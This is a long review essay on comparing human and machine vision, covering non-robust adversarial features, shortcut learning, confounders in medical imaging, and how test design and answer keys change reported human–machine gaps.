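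A new network learned from these pictures alone. The researchers tested it on ordinary photographs, with no alterations and with the true labels.

| Pictures used for training | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, successor's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

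Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to fool one network, learning to recognise them would not have helped with new photographs. So the patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, where they correlate with the true category. The version with successor labels is the stricter test, because a network that learned what birds look like would label birds "cat" and score close to zero.

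The results have held up well. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical researchers both reproduced the effect. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with successor labels.

The figures of Crawford and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much these patterns improve accuracy. Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, discourages it from using non-robust features. A network trained this way classified 87.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, against 94.1% for a normally trained one. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, the adversarially trained network was still right 61.6% of the time, and the normally trained one 0.7%. If adversarial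 training has little other effect, the non-robust features add about six percentage points of accuracy on unaltered photographs.

### Objections and replies

Ordinary cues may leak into the altered pictures. An algorithm that pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and the new network could learn from that faint cue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with a simple linear model restricted to features that provably withstand small changes. Trained on the pictures with random labels, the model was right on 23.5% of ordinary test photographs, so some of the 63.3% above probably comes from ordinary cues. Trained on the pictures with successor labels, it scored 6.8%, below chance, as expected if the ordinary cues in that set are misleading. Goh's result is only a lower bound on the leak in the random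 version, but it gives no reason to discount the 43.7% from the successor version.

**Copying.** The first network learned from correct labels, and its knowledge might pass to the second through the choice of alterations. In the same discussion, Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's mistakes, or from its answers to unrelated pictures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that one network passes features to another, and note that this works even between networks of different designs. This seems a sufficient answer, because a pattern could help the second network with new photographs only if those photographs contain it, no matter how the network learned it.

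**Bugs.** Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that exploit the weaknesses of one network. His algorithm altered each picture to make that network choose the wrong category while ten others, trained from different random starts, still chose the right one. The pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Pictures made by the usual method fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the training experiment with his pictures, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned only the successor rule, and gave the next category in the list for 75.9% of them.

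He also built a dataset whose images contain no fragile patterns for a network to exploit. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The network trained on them became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels. A simple rule could still sort the images after changes 90 times as large as those that fooled the network.

Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its claim. The reply doesn't settle whether networks prefer hidden features to visible ones. For a network trained on successor labels, the visible features of an ordinary bird photograph now mean "cat", while its hidden features still mean "bird". With a cap on the change to each pixel, Nakkiran's network followed the hidden cue on 23.7%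 of photographs and the visible one on 40.4%. With a cap on the overall size of the change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. Ilyas and his co-authors report that their own networks followed the hidden cue more often. So networks can learn hidden patterns even when visible cues compete with them, but which cue they follow more often depends on how the experimenter alters the images.

Crawford and colleagues have since estimated how common each kind of failure is. For every altered picture that fooled a network, they measured how much the alteration shifted the answers of four other networks with the same design but different random starts. If those answers shifted by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories, the alteration had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. About 40% of successful attacks fell below this threshold when each pixel could change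 by 3 steps out of 255, 14.5% with 5 steps, and 0.2% with 8. So very small alterations often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always change patterns that the networks share.

**Other ways of learning.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help whichever way a network learns. They made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each using several methods that need no labels. They then trained a simple classifier, with labels, to name the categories from what each network had learned. One of the methods, contrastive learning, teaches a network to respond alike to two altered copies of the same picture. On CIFAR-10, it kept 79.1% of its normal accuracy with robust features and 43.3% with non-robust ones. The lowest figure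 for non-robust features among the four methods they compared was 30.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. But a method trained without labels learns whatever features help it match or rebuild pictures, and a faint pattern may help little with either, even if it predicts the category well. Their result shows that the patterns are hard to find without labels, but not that they are absent.

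These patterns may also be less alien than the debate suggests. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many of them are small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Consistent with this, Crawford and colleagues found that a network trained normally on pictures meant to contain only robust features was right 2.0% of the time under the 8-step attack. They explain that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, which the network picked out again.

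Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples can also come from superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features then overlap, so changing some can disturb others. In small artificial models, superposition and robustness to attacks each affected the other. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training alters superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. If that is right, superposition explains why a network's features are fragile, but leaves open whether each feature carries true information about the picture.

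### Prediction is not enough

A pattern that predicts the category of new photographs might still be useless elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass.

| Decision rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | Images under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Fails | Fails | Fails |
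| Overfitted | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended | Works | Works | Works |

Ordinary benchmarks stop at the third column, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the rule the designers intended. The experiment with wrong-looking labels stops there too. It shows that non-robust features are more than overfitting, because they work on photographs the network has never seen. In the discussion of that experiment, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer treated these features as another example of networks relying on superficial correlations.

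Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, traces the difficulty to an older problem in philosophy. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, so we can't use past success to decide which of the two to extend to the future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of which similarities are worth following. A network has no such history, so Buckner suggests that it may start from other similarities, some of which might serve science better than ours. He speculates that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, owes its success to such patterns, which spread across a whole protein chain and which people can't take in.

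Buckner's main proposal is to add a third possibility to signal and noise, the artefact, which is a product of the method of observation that can still be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route where, on sunny days, the flickering light reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that drifts across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it was not part of the forest.

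A feature that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many animals have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. These contrasts may matter a great deal to a bird choosing a mate. It also isn't always clear what counts as an artefact, because that depends on what the observer wants to know. Lens flare, for example, spoils a measurement, but a film director may add it on purpose.

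Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers can find out which design choices produce which features, as they did for the chequerboard patterns that early image generators left in their pictures. They can look for the same feature with many different methods, because a feature that keeps turning up is less likely to come from any one of them. And they can intervene, since changing a real property should have effects and changing an artefact should not. (Treating the migraine would have done nothing to the forest.)

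Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods is close to the second suggestion, and non-robust features do badly on that test. Crawford and colleagues' use of four extra networks is a weaker version of it, because the networks shared a design and a set of training pictures, and could also share an artefact. Intervention is harder to apply to naming objects. Painting over a cat's stripes doesn't turn it into another animal, but neither does clipping its fur to change its outline, so shape, the cue people trust most, would fail this test too. Buckner himself allows that it may be too much to demand causal power in every science.

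### What medical images reveal

In medicine, researchers can often find out what a pattern corresponds to, because they have records and measurements besides the image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports on networks trained with large collections of heart ultrasound videos to predict a patient's age, sex and race. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less well, and their performance on race did not carry over well from one institution to another.

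Doctors don't routinely use ultrasound to judge a patient's age, but they have independently documented ways the heart changes with age, and it also differs between the sexes. The networks therefore use regularities that people seldom rely on but that have a known basis in anatomy. The usual ultrasound measurements don't differ appreciably between races, however, and the team's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that happen to be more common in one group of patients than in another.

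A calculation shows why such a route would fail at a new hospital. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a visible heart condition affects 40% of patients in the first and 20% in the second. A network that assigns every patient with the condition to the first group, and everyone else to the second, is right 60% of the time. At a hospital where the condition is equally common in both groups, the same rule is right 50% of the time, even though the network detects the condition as well as before.

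The result is less clear for other kinds of image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reported that networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. The ultrasound paper describes such predictions as accurate for chest X-rays, chest CT scans and mammograms, and as surprising because racial categories are imprecise. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs, without any images. Models can therefore predict race without a visible anatomical difference. A patient's measurements can be statistically linked to the race in their record through illness, treatment or the way a clinic takes its measurements, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

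A link of this kind does the most harm when the network is meant to detect something else. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays used signs of which hospital took the X-ray. These signs predict the diagnosis as long as the X-rays of infected and healthy patients come from different hospitals, but they carry no information about any one patient's lungs.

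*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino et al., 2022) describes a more ambiguous case, in which networks read mammograms using fine detail that radiologists ignore. This detail might include early signs of disease that radiologists have never learned to look for, but it might also include traces of a particular imaging machine. The fact that radiologists ignore it is only weak evidence that it is uninformative, because people also overlook useful information in experiments where the answer is known.

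### People leave information unused too

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and a ResNet-50 to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments, which together formed a shape. The researchers decided which features predicted the category, so the regularities were real by design.

In each of the first four experiments, either of two features was enough to identify a figure's category. One was always the overall shape. The other varied by experiment; it was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. With segment colour, for example, every figure in one category had a red segment and no other figure did. Test figures then showed the two features together, in conflict or one at a time.

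Each of the four experiments had 25 participants. People relied on shape in the three experiments where the other feature was patch position, segment colour or patch size. When the test figures had no coherent shape and only the other feature gave the answer, their average scores were between 20% and 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. In the fourth experiment, where the other feature was the colour of the whole figure, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. The network leaned towards the other feature in all four.

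The researchers then made shape less reliable. Only 80% of the training figures had a meaningful shape, while the other feature still indicated the category every time. Someone who used shape and guessed when there was none could get 84% of these figures right, while someone who used the other feature could get them all right. People kept using shape, and their scores on figures without a meaningful shape stayed at chance. The exception was again the colour of the whole figure, which 18 of 25 people now used rather than shape.

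The network switched almost entirely to the more reliable feature. It did so even when earlier training on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures had given it a preference for shape, and even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers. The frozen layers must already have encoded the other features, so the network only had to learn new weights for them.

Competition from shape doesn't explain the human result. In a further experiment, no figure had a meaningful shape, and each group of people had one other feature to learn.

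| The only feature that gave the category | People's accuracy on new figures (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one segment | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them two examples, gave them three seconds per figure instead of one, and raised the reward. After 300 training figures, these participants still performed at chance when the feature was the segment or the patch.

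All the features were clearly visible, so this is not a failure of eyesight. The researchers suspect working memory is the limit, because a person has to notice five colours, work out which one matters and remember which category it belongs to. More practice might have helped, and networks usually get far more of it. Still, people relied on a less accurate cue when another visible cue was always right. A radiologist could do the same with a mammogram, where there is no set of rules to check against.

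### Right answers without a picture

The patterns discussed so far are in the image, but a vision-language model can also exploit regularities in the questions. Asked for the colour of a banana, it can answer "yellow" without using the image. That answer may be correct and may reflect real knowledge about bananas, but it isn't evidence of perception.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a test in which five commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 4,751 questions about real images, once with the images and once without. For 2,190 of the questions (46.1%), at least one model answered correctly without the image.

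That number counts a question if any of the five models got it right, so lucky guesses can inflate it. On a question with four options, five models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. Leaving out one model lowered the share to between 38.3% and 45.6%, depending on which model was left out. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without an image and 38.4% of those with one. The paper presents these as exploratory observations. They show that many of the questions can be answered without looking at the image, but not that the models failed to look at it when they had it.

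Other questions are much harder to answer without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested openly available models on a benchmark that controls how the questions are phrased. On the basic version of each question, the models were right 40% to 69% of the time with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Since nothing else changed, nearly all of the score must have come from the image. How well a model can score without the image therefore depends largely on the questions.

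*Seeing without Looking* (2026) instead discards part of what the language model receives from the image encoder. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a certain object is in a picture, two small models lost only about 3% when a random 75% of the image's tokens, the lists of numbers that represent its patches, were removed. With 25% removed, they did slightly better than with all of them. The paper suggests that the benchmark may not depend on vision, but a quarter of the tokens, scattered over the whole picture, may be enough to detect an object such as a dog. In a vision transformer, each token also includes information from all the other patches by the time it reaches the language model. The result is therefore better evidence that the tokens contain overlapping information than that the models answer without using the image. Testing whether they do would require removing all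 the tokens.

### Three standards for a legitimate cue

People in this debate use different standards for whether a regularity is real, and the verdict on each case depends on the standard. One standard is successful prediction on new images of the same kind, which Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated. Another is that the regularity still holds when conditions change. The most demanding is that the cue is relevant to what is being judged, as the ageing of the heart is to a patient's age.

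| Cue | Predicts on new images of the same kind | Holds when conditions change | Bears on the thing to be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features of photographs | Yes | Not under deliberate alteration | Unknown, though some may be parts of visible features |
| Quirks of a single network | No | No | No |
| A segment's colour in artificial figures | Yes | As long as the researchers keep the rule | Yes, by construction |
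| Signs of age in heart ultrasound | Yes | Yes, across institutions | Yes |
| Signs of race in heart ultrasound | To some extent | Poorly | Apparently only through other characteristics |
| Hospital marks in X-rays for COVID-19 | Yes | Not when the link between hospital and diagnosis breaks | No |
| Predictable answers to questions about images | Yes | Not with better-controlled questions | Not in a test of vision |

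Predictive success alone is clearly too weak a test of whether a regularity is real, because hospital marks pass it. The test does rule out the quirks of a single network, which don't help predict anything in a new photograph.

Stability is a better standard, but it requires deciding which changes matter. Non-robust features fail when an attacker alters the pixels. When a biologist sorts her own photographs, nobody is in a position to do that, so this weakness may not matter to her, and the features may help her classify a few more photographs correctly. The same weakness would be unacceptable in a camera that controls access to a building. Human cues also fail under some changes. People did worse than the better networks on rotated, noisy and falsely coloured photographs, but nobody concludes from this that the shapes people rely on are unreal.

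The third standard gives the most satisfying verdicts but is the hardest to apply, because it requires knowing what a cue corresponds to in the world, and nobody knows that for a pattern nobody can see. It also depends on the task, since hospital marks would be a good cue for sorting X-rays by hospital. And it can easily turn into asking whether an expert would use the cue, which would make every regularity that only machines use illegitimate by definition. That test would wrongly reject the networks' predictions from heart ultrasound, which use real signs of age that doctors had documented but did not routinely use.

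Radiologists' indifference to the fine detail in mammograms is therefore only weak evidence that the detail is unrelated to cancer. It would be more useful to test whether the detail still predicts confirmed cancers at hospitals with different equipment, and whether pathologists can find something in the tissue that corresponds to it.

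## How much of the gap is made by the test and its answer key?

Researchers who compare human and machine vision choose the pictures, set the viewing time and decide which answers count as correct. Each choice can widen or narrow the gap in scores without changing what the person or the model can see. Researchers have tried to measure the effect of these choices by changing the test and running it again.

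### Competence and performance

Firestone builds his argument on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, people who know the grammar still lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another because they run short of memory.

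Psychologists who study infants rely on this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects resting on a surface and objects floating without support, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as though surprised.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had human parents raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes the vocal tract a poor explanation for why chimpanzees don't learn language as humans do.

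Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. He illustrates each with an experiment.

The distinction lets anyone determined to credit a system with a hidden ability blame every failure on another obstacle. Firestone himself allows that Nim might succeed on a still more accommodating test. It seems safest to credit an observer with an ability only after it has shown that ability on some test.

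### A network with a retina

One example of why human limits matter is the altered panda image that a network labeled a gibbon. The alteration was smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. On many screens, the altered image would be physically identical to the original, so people would have no change to respond to.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, placed a model of the retina in front of their networks. The retina model blurred each picture more towards the edges, as the eye does. An algorithm then altered photographs so that a group of ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by visual noise, and pressed one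 of two buttons.

Any damage to a picture might cause mistakes, so the researchers added two controls. In one, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which does similar damage but means the pattern no longer lines up with the picture. In the other, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog.

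In that second control, people chose the option favoured by the alteration more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. This is the best evidence in the study, because damage alone would not make an aeroplane look more like a dog than like a cat. Accuracy also fell. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse on the altered photographs than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on the altered photographs than on ones with the upside-down pattern.

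Firestone presents this as a case where giving the machine a human limit shrank a difference. But the experiment also used ten networks instead of one, brief exposures, and alterations of 32 steps out of 255, which are large enough for people to notice. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that the retina and the number of networks both mattered, but they explored this only informally, on a single picture of a cat. The result doesn't show how much the retina contributed, or whether people respond to the much fainter patterns in the previous section.

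People with no time limit generally still named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Longer viewing lets the brain use its feedback connections, which these networks lack, and that may make people more resistant to the alterations. People may instead be as vulnerable as the networks, but to different alterations, which nobody can design using a network so unlike the brain.

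### People with the machine's labels

Networks also confidently label "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people. An algorithm evolves these patterns until a network assigns them to a category such as "bagel" or "crossword puzzle". A person might describe one as black and white bars on a swirling background, but a classifier can only choose from its list of labels.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, restricted people's answers in a similar way. They showed 200 people 48 fooling images, each with the label AlexNet had given it and a label from one of the other images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. Other groups chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, or among all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of the people choosing among all 48 labels agreed with AlexNet more often than chance would predict.

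Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and consider that figure misleading. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels would match the network on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it on one. By that count, 45% of people would agree with the network by guessing at random. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

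Dujmović and his co-authors prefer average agreement, which the table gives for some of the original experiments and one of their own. The last column corrects for guessing, as κ does, to make tasks with different numbers of options comparable.

| Task | Average agreement with the network | Guessing | Agreement beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48.4% |
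| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23.2% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| Eight images like television static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| Ten images, network's label and three random ones | 49.8% | 25% | 33.1% |
| The same ten images, network's label and three similar ones | 28.5% | 25% | 4.7% |

The last two rows come from the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues. One of the images contains a glowing orange curve, which the network calls a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice next to three random labels but a harder one next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", and with alternatives like these, agreement fell almost to the level of guessing. People seem to have used colour or curvature to rule out unlikely labels, and then guessed from the rest.

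Agreement also varied widely from image to image. Most of it came from a minority of fooling images that looked like what the network called them, such as one that resembles a chain-link fence. When the researchers replaced ten images with others that the network assigned to the same categories, agreement could fall below chance. So the images that the network classified as penguins, for example, did not reliably look like penguins to people.

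Both analyses are sound, but they answer different questions. Zhou and Firestone show that people can pick up some of the information behind the network's answers, contrary to earlier descriptions of these images as totally unrecognisable. Dujmović and colleagues show that the overlap is small. Their comparison with the network, which stayed more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available, is weaker evidence because the images had been evolved to produce that confidence in a network, not in people.

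The choice between free naming and a short list of options matters outside vision too. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied distorted speech that a speech-recognition program could transcribe. An earlier study had concluded that people heard only noise, because no listener could write down the messages. Lepori and Firestone asked for simpler judgements, and listeners could tell the messages from the same recordings played backwards, complete familiar phrases and solve spoken sums. Free naming can therefore miss part of what people perceive. But a list of options can supply part of the answer, as the volcano shows, so the result always needs to be compared with one from harder alternatives.

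### Patches chosen for each observer

Firestone's remaining remedy, a task suited to each observer, applies to an experiment by Ullman and colleagues (2016). They cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At some point, recognition dropped sharply. The "recognition gap" is the size of this drop, so it is 0.7 if 90% of people recognise one patch and 20% recognise a slightly reduced version. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models of the time lacked.

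However, every pair of patches in that study was chosen by testing people, so the two patches fell on either side of the point where people stop recognizing the object. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with BagNet-33 in place of the human participants. Their program kept the crop with the highest probability, according to the network, of being the right object, and stopped when every smaller or blurrier version fell below 50%. On patches chosen this way from Ullman's photographs, the network's gap was 0.99. Another team had already found that patches selected for a network produced only a small gap in people.

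Part of this follows from the method, since a search that stops where the probability crosses 50% will always find some gap. But the gap didn't have to be close to the maximum, and the original study selected patches for people in much the same way. The figures also measure different things. The human figure is a share of people, who may each fail at a slightly different point, while the network's figure is the probability given by one network, so they don't show that the network's limit is sharper than a person's.

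The experiment removes one supposed difference, a sharp limit found only in people, but people and BagNet-33 still need different patches to recognise the same object. Firestone considers this the less important difference and compares it to a child's preference for stickers over money. But it is the main result for anyone asking which cues an observer relies on.

### Same or different

Firestone also looked for a difference that would remain under fair testing, and chose judging whether two shapes are the same. The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test has 23 problems, and in each the observer must discover the rule that sorts simple drawings into two classes. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on it. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touch or one encloses the other, but stayed at or near chance when the rule was that the shapes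 match. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million.

None of Firestone's remedies seemed to help here. Blurring the network's input wouldn't make the task easier. People and networks choose between the same two answers. Nothing about the drawings obviously favours people, since even ducklings and insects can learn to tell same from different. He concluded that the difference was probably fundamental, at least for networks of this kind.

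Funke and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a larger network of the same general kind, can do the task. The networks that failed had at most six layers. ResNet-50 had already learned to classify photographs, and they trained it on 28,000 drawings per problem. It reached high accuracy on all 23 problems, including those about sameness. With only 1,000 drawings, it still did worse on sameness than on spatial relations.

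So feed-forward convolutional networks can learn the task, but they may learn it less efficiently than people do. Firestone called this work a brute-force solution. Funke and colleagues reply that efficiency is hard to compare, because an adult who learns the rule from six drawings has spent a lifetime looking at matching and non-matching objects. A human visual system trained from scratch might also find it harder to judge whether two shapes are the same than whether they touch.

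They make a similar point about feedback. Kim, Ricci and Serre had found that a network with an attention mechanism could learn sameness more easily, and thought that the brain's feedback connections probably matter for the task. But a mechanism can help with a task without being necessary for it. Any network with feedback that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a longer network without feedback, so the two designs are less distinct than they seem.

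It is still unclear whether ResNet-50 learned what "same" means. The researchers tested it on new drawings of the kind it was trained on, and their own study of closed contours had shown that a score on such a test is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

### How good is the human standard?

Firestone's remedies mostly concern how to treat the machine. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, discusses the humans it is compared with. He coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In some studies, for example, children sat on a parent's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and the researchers attributed the difference in results to species.

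This habit could distort comparisons of how much training people and networks need. A child who learns to recognise a toy after ten minutes of play seems to have learned from one example, whereas a network needs a great many. Buckner objects that the child has seen the toy from many angles. At 10 to 12 images a second, a rough frame rate for human vision, ten minutes provide 6,000 to 7,200 views. Because the brain also replays experiences during sleep, he suggests a count in the tens of thousands. At 10 images a second, a person takes in 1.2 million views, the number of photographs AlexNet was trained on, in about 33 hours.

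The comparison can't be exact. Successive views of a toy are nearly identical and teach less than the same number of photographs of different toys. Most of the child's views also lacked the labels that came with the photographs. Buckner admits that deciding which features of human learning should count is difficult. His argument undermines claims about efficiency that treat the child's play as a single example, but it doesn't show that networks learn as efficiently as people.

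The human answers used to judge a model can change greatly with how long people look at an image. In a study by Elsayed and colleagues, people who saw one altered spider for 63 milliseconds often took it for a snake, but people with unlimited time seldom make such mistakes. Neither condition gives the true human score. A glance is better for isolating the first wave of visual processing, which most resembles a feed-forward network, while unlimited viewing is better for deciding whether a network could replace a person who will have time to look.

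**Choice of participants.** The two annotators behind the ImageNet baseline performed so differently that choosing one over the other would have reversed the conclusion about whether machines beat people. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, cite a claim of superhuman image classification that relied on a single annotator, and language benchmarks that don't report how many people took part. They recommend deciding in advance whether the comparison needs novices or experts, recruiting people from outside the research team and reporting how much individuals vary.

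They also recommend pilot studies and trials that catch inattentive participants, since people get tired and online workers get distracted. Participants' screens also differ, which matters when pictures are small or blurred. A network has none of these problems, but it can't draw on everyday experience.

Buckner worries that researchers set the human standard too high, while Cowley and colleagues mostly criticise claims that machines have beaten people, where careless testing of people sets the standard too low. Bad human data can therefore make machines look either worse or better than they are, so correcting it won't always favour machines.

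### Who decides what counts as correct?

Even a perfectly matched test needs an answer key, and for some pictures the key is a convention. The cat with elephant skin is neither animal, so whether "cat" or "elephant" counts as correct is a choice. When Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures to measure error consistency, they counted only the shape as correct. By that key, people were right 78% of the time and ResNet-50 18%. Judging by their shape biases, people gave the texture as their answer about 3% of the time and ResNet-50 about 63%. If only texture counted as correct, the same answers would put ResNet-50 ahead by about 60 points.

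Adversarial images have a similar problem. Elsayed and colleagues note that such an image is supposed to cause a mistake, not just an answer that people would reject. If human judgement defined what counts as a mistake, no image could fool a person. But an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene, so it is hard to say what its true category is. They used the label that people had given the original photograph and assumed that small changes don't affect the category. That is reasonable for a slightly altered photograph of a cat, but it means the study judges both the network and hurried people against labels from people who had no time limit.

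Similarly, Buckner argues that a network that labels a fooling image "crossword puzzle" may be correctly identifying what the pattern most resembles. People can say that something looks like a crossword but isn't one, while a classifier's labels don't allow for that distinction. Firestone gives the example of Michelangelo's *David*, which one person might call "man" and another "marble" even though both see it the same way.

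Ordinary photographs usually show a definite object, but they often show more than one. A picture of a desk may contain a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, each with its own ImageNet label, but only one counts as correct under the official key. The audits in the first section also found that many official labels are disputable or wrong.

Three other audits examined how this affects scores. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's test images, allowing several per image. On these labels, recent models improved on their predecessors by much less than the official scores suggested. Some models now also predicted the new labels better than the official labels did. Part of the apparent progress probably came from models learning quirks of the original labelling.

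In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) asked trained people to mark every acceptable label on 40,000 images, then tested five trained people on the full list of 1,000 categories. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. Measured with a fairer answer key and against better-prepared people, machines caught up several years later than in the 2015 result.

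In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed by hand the mistakes that a few leading models still made. The best models already scored about 97% when several labels were allowed per image. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes were acceptable answers, which would reduce a 3% error rate to a little over 1.5%. But many of the others were plainly wrong to a human reviewer, and the team collected 68 images with such errors as a test for future models.

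Wrong labels can also make the less accurate of two models score higher. Suppose 100 labels in a test of 1,000 images are wrong. Model A names the object correctly in 95% of all images. Model B names it correctly in only 90% of the correctly labelled images, but it has learned the labellers' habits and repeats 60 of the 100 wrong labels.

| | Matches the key | Names the object correctly |
|---|---|---|
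| Model A | 855 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Model B | 870 of 1,000 | at most 850 of 1,000 |

Model B scores 1.5 points higher, although it is at least 10 points worse at naming objects. The example exaggerates the effect, but much smaller faults would be enough to reverse the ranking of leading models that differ by a fraction of a point.

Better labels still depend on human judgment, because people decide which of the extra labels are acceptable. If a network detected a real difference between two species of bird that no annotator could see, annotators relabeling the images would still mark it wrong. Only an answer key that doesn't rely on human vision, such as a genetic test, could show that the network was right. The heart ultrasound study had such a key for age, since a patient's date of birth doesn't depend on how anyone reads the video.

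### When the purpose fixes the answer

In medicine and driving, the right answer often doesn't depend on how anyone perceives the image. A biopsy can show that a patient had a tumour, and a pedestrian was or wasn't on the road. A network that misses the tumour or the pedestrian has failed, even if the cues it relies on are informative on other images. Whether it would have succeeded with a sharper picture or a longer list of labels matters only if it will have those in use.

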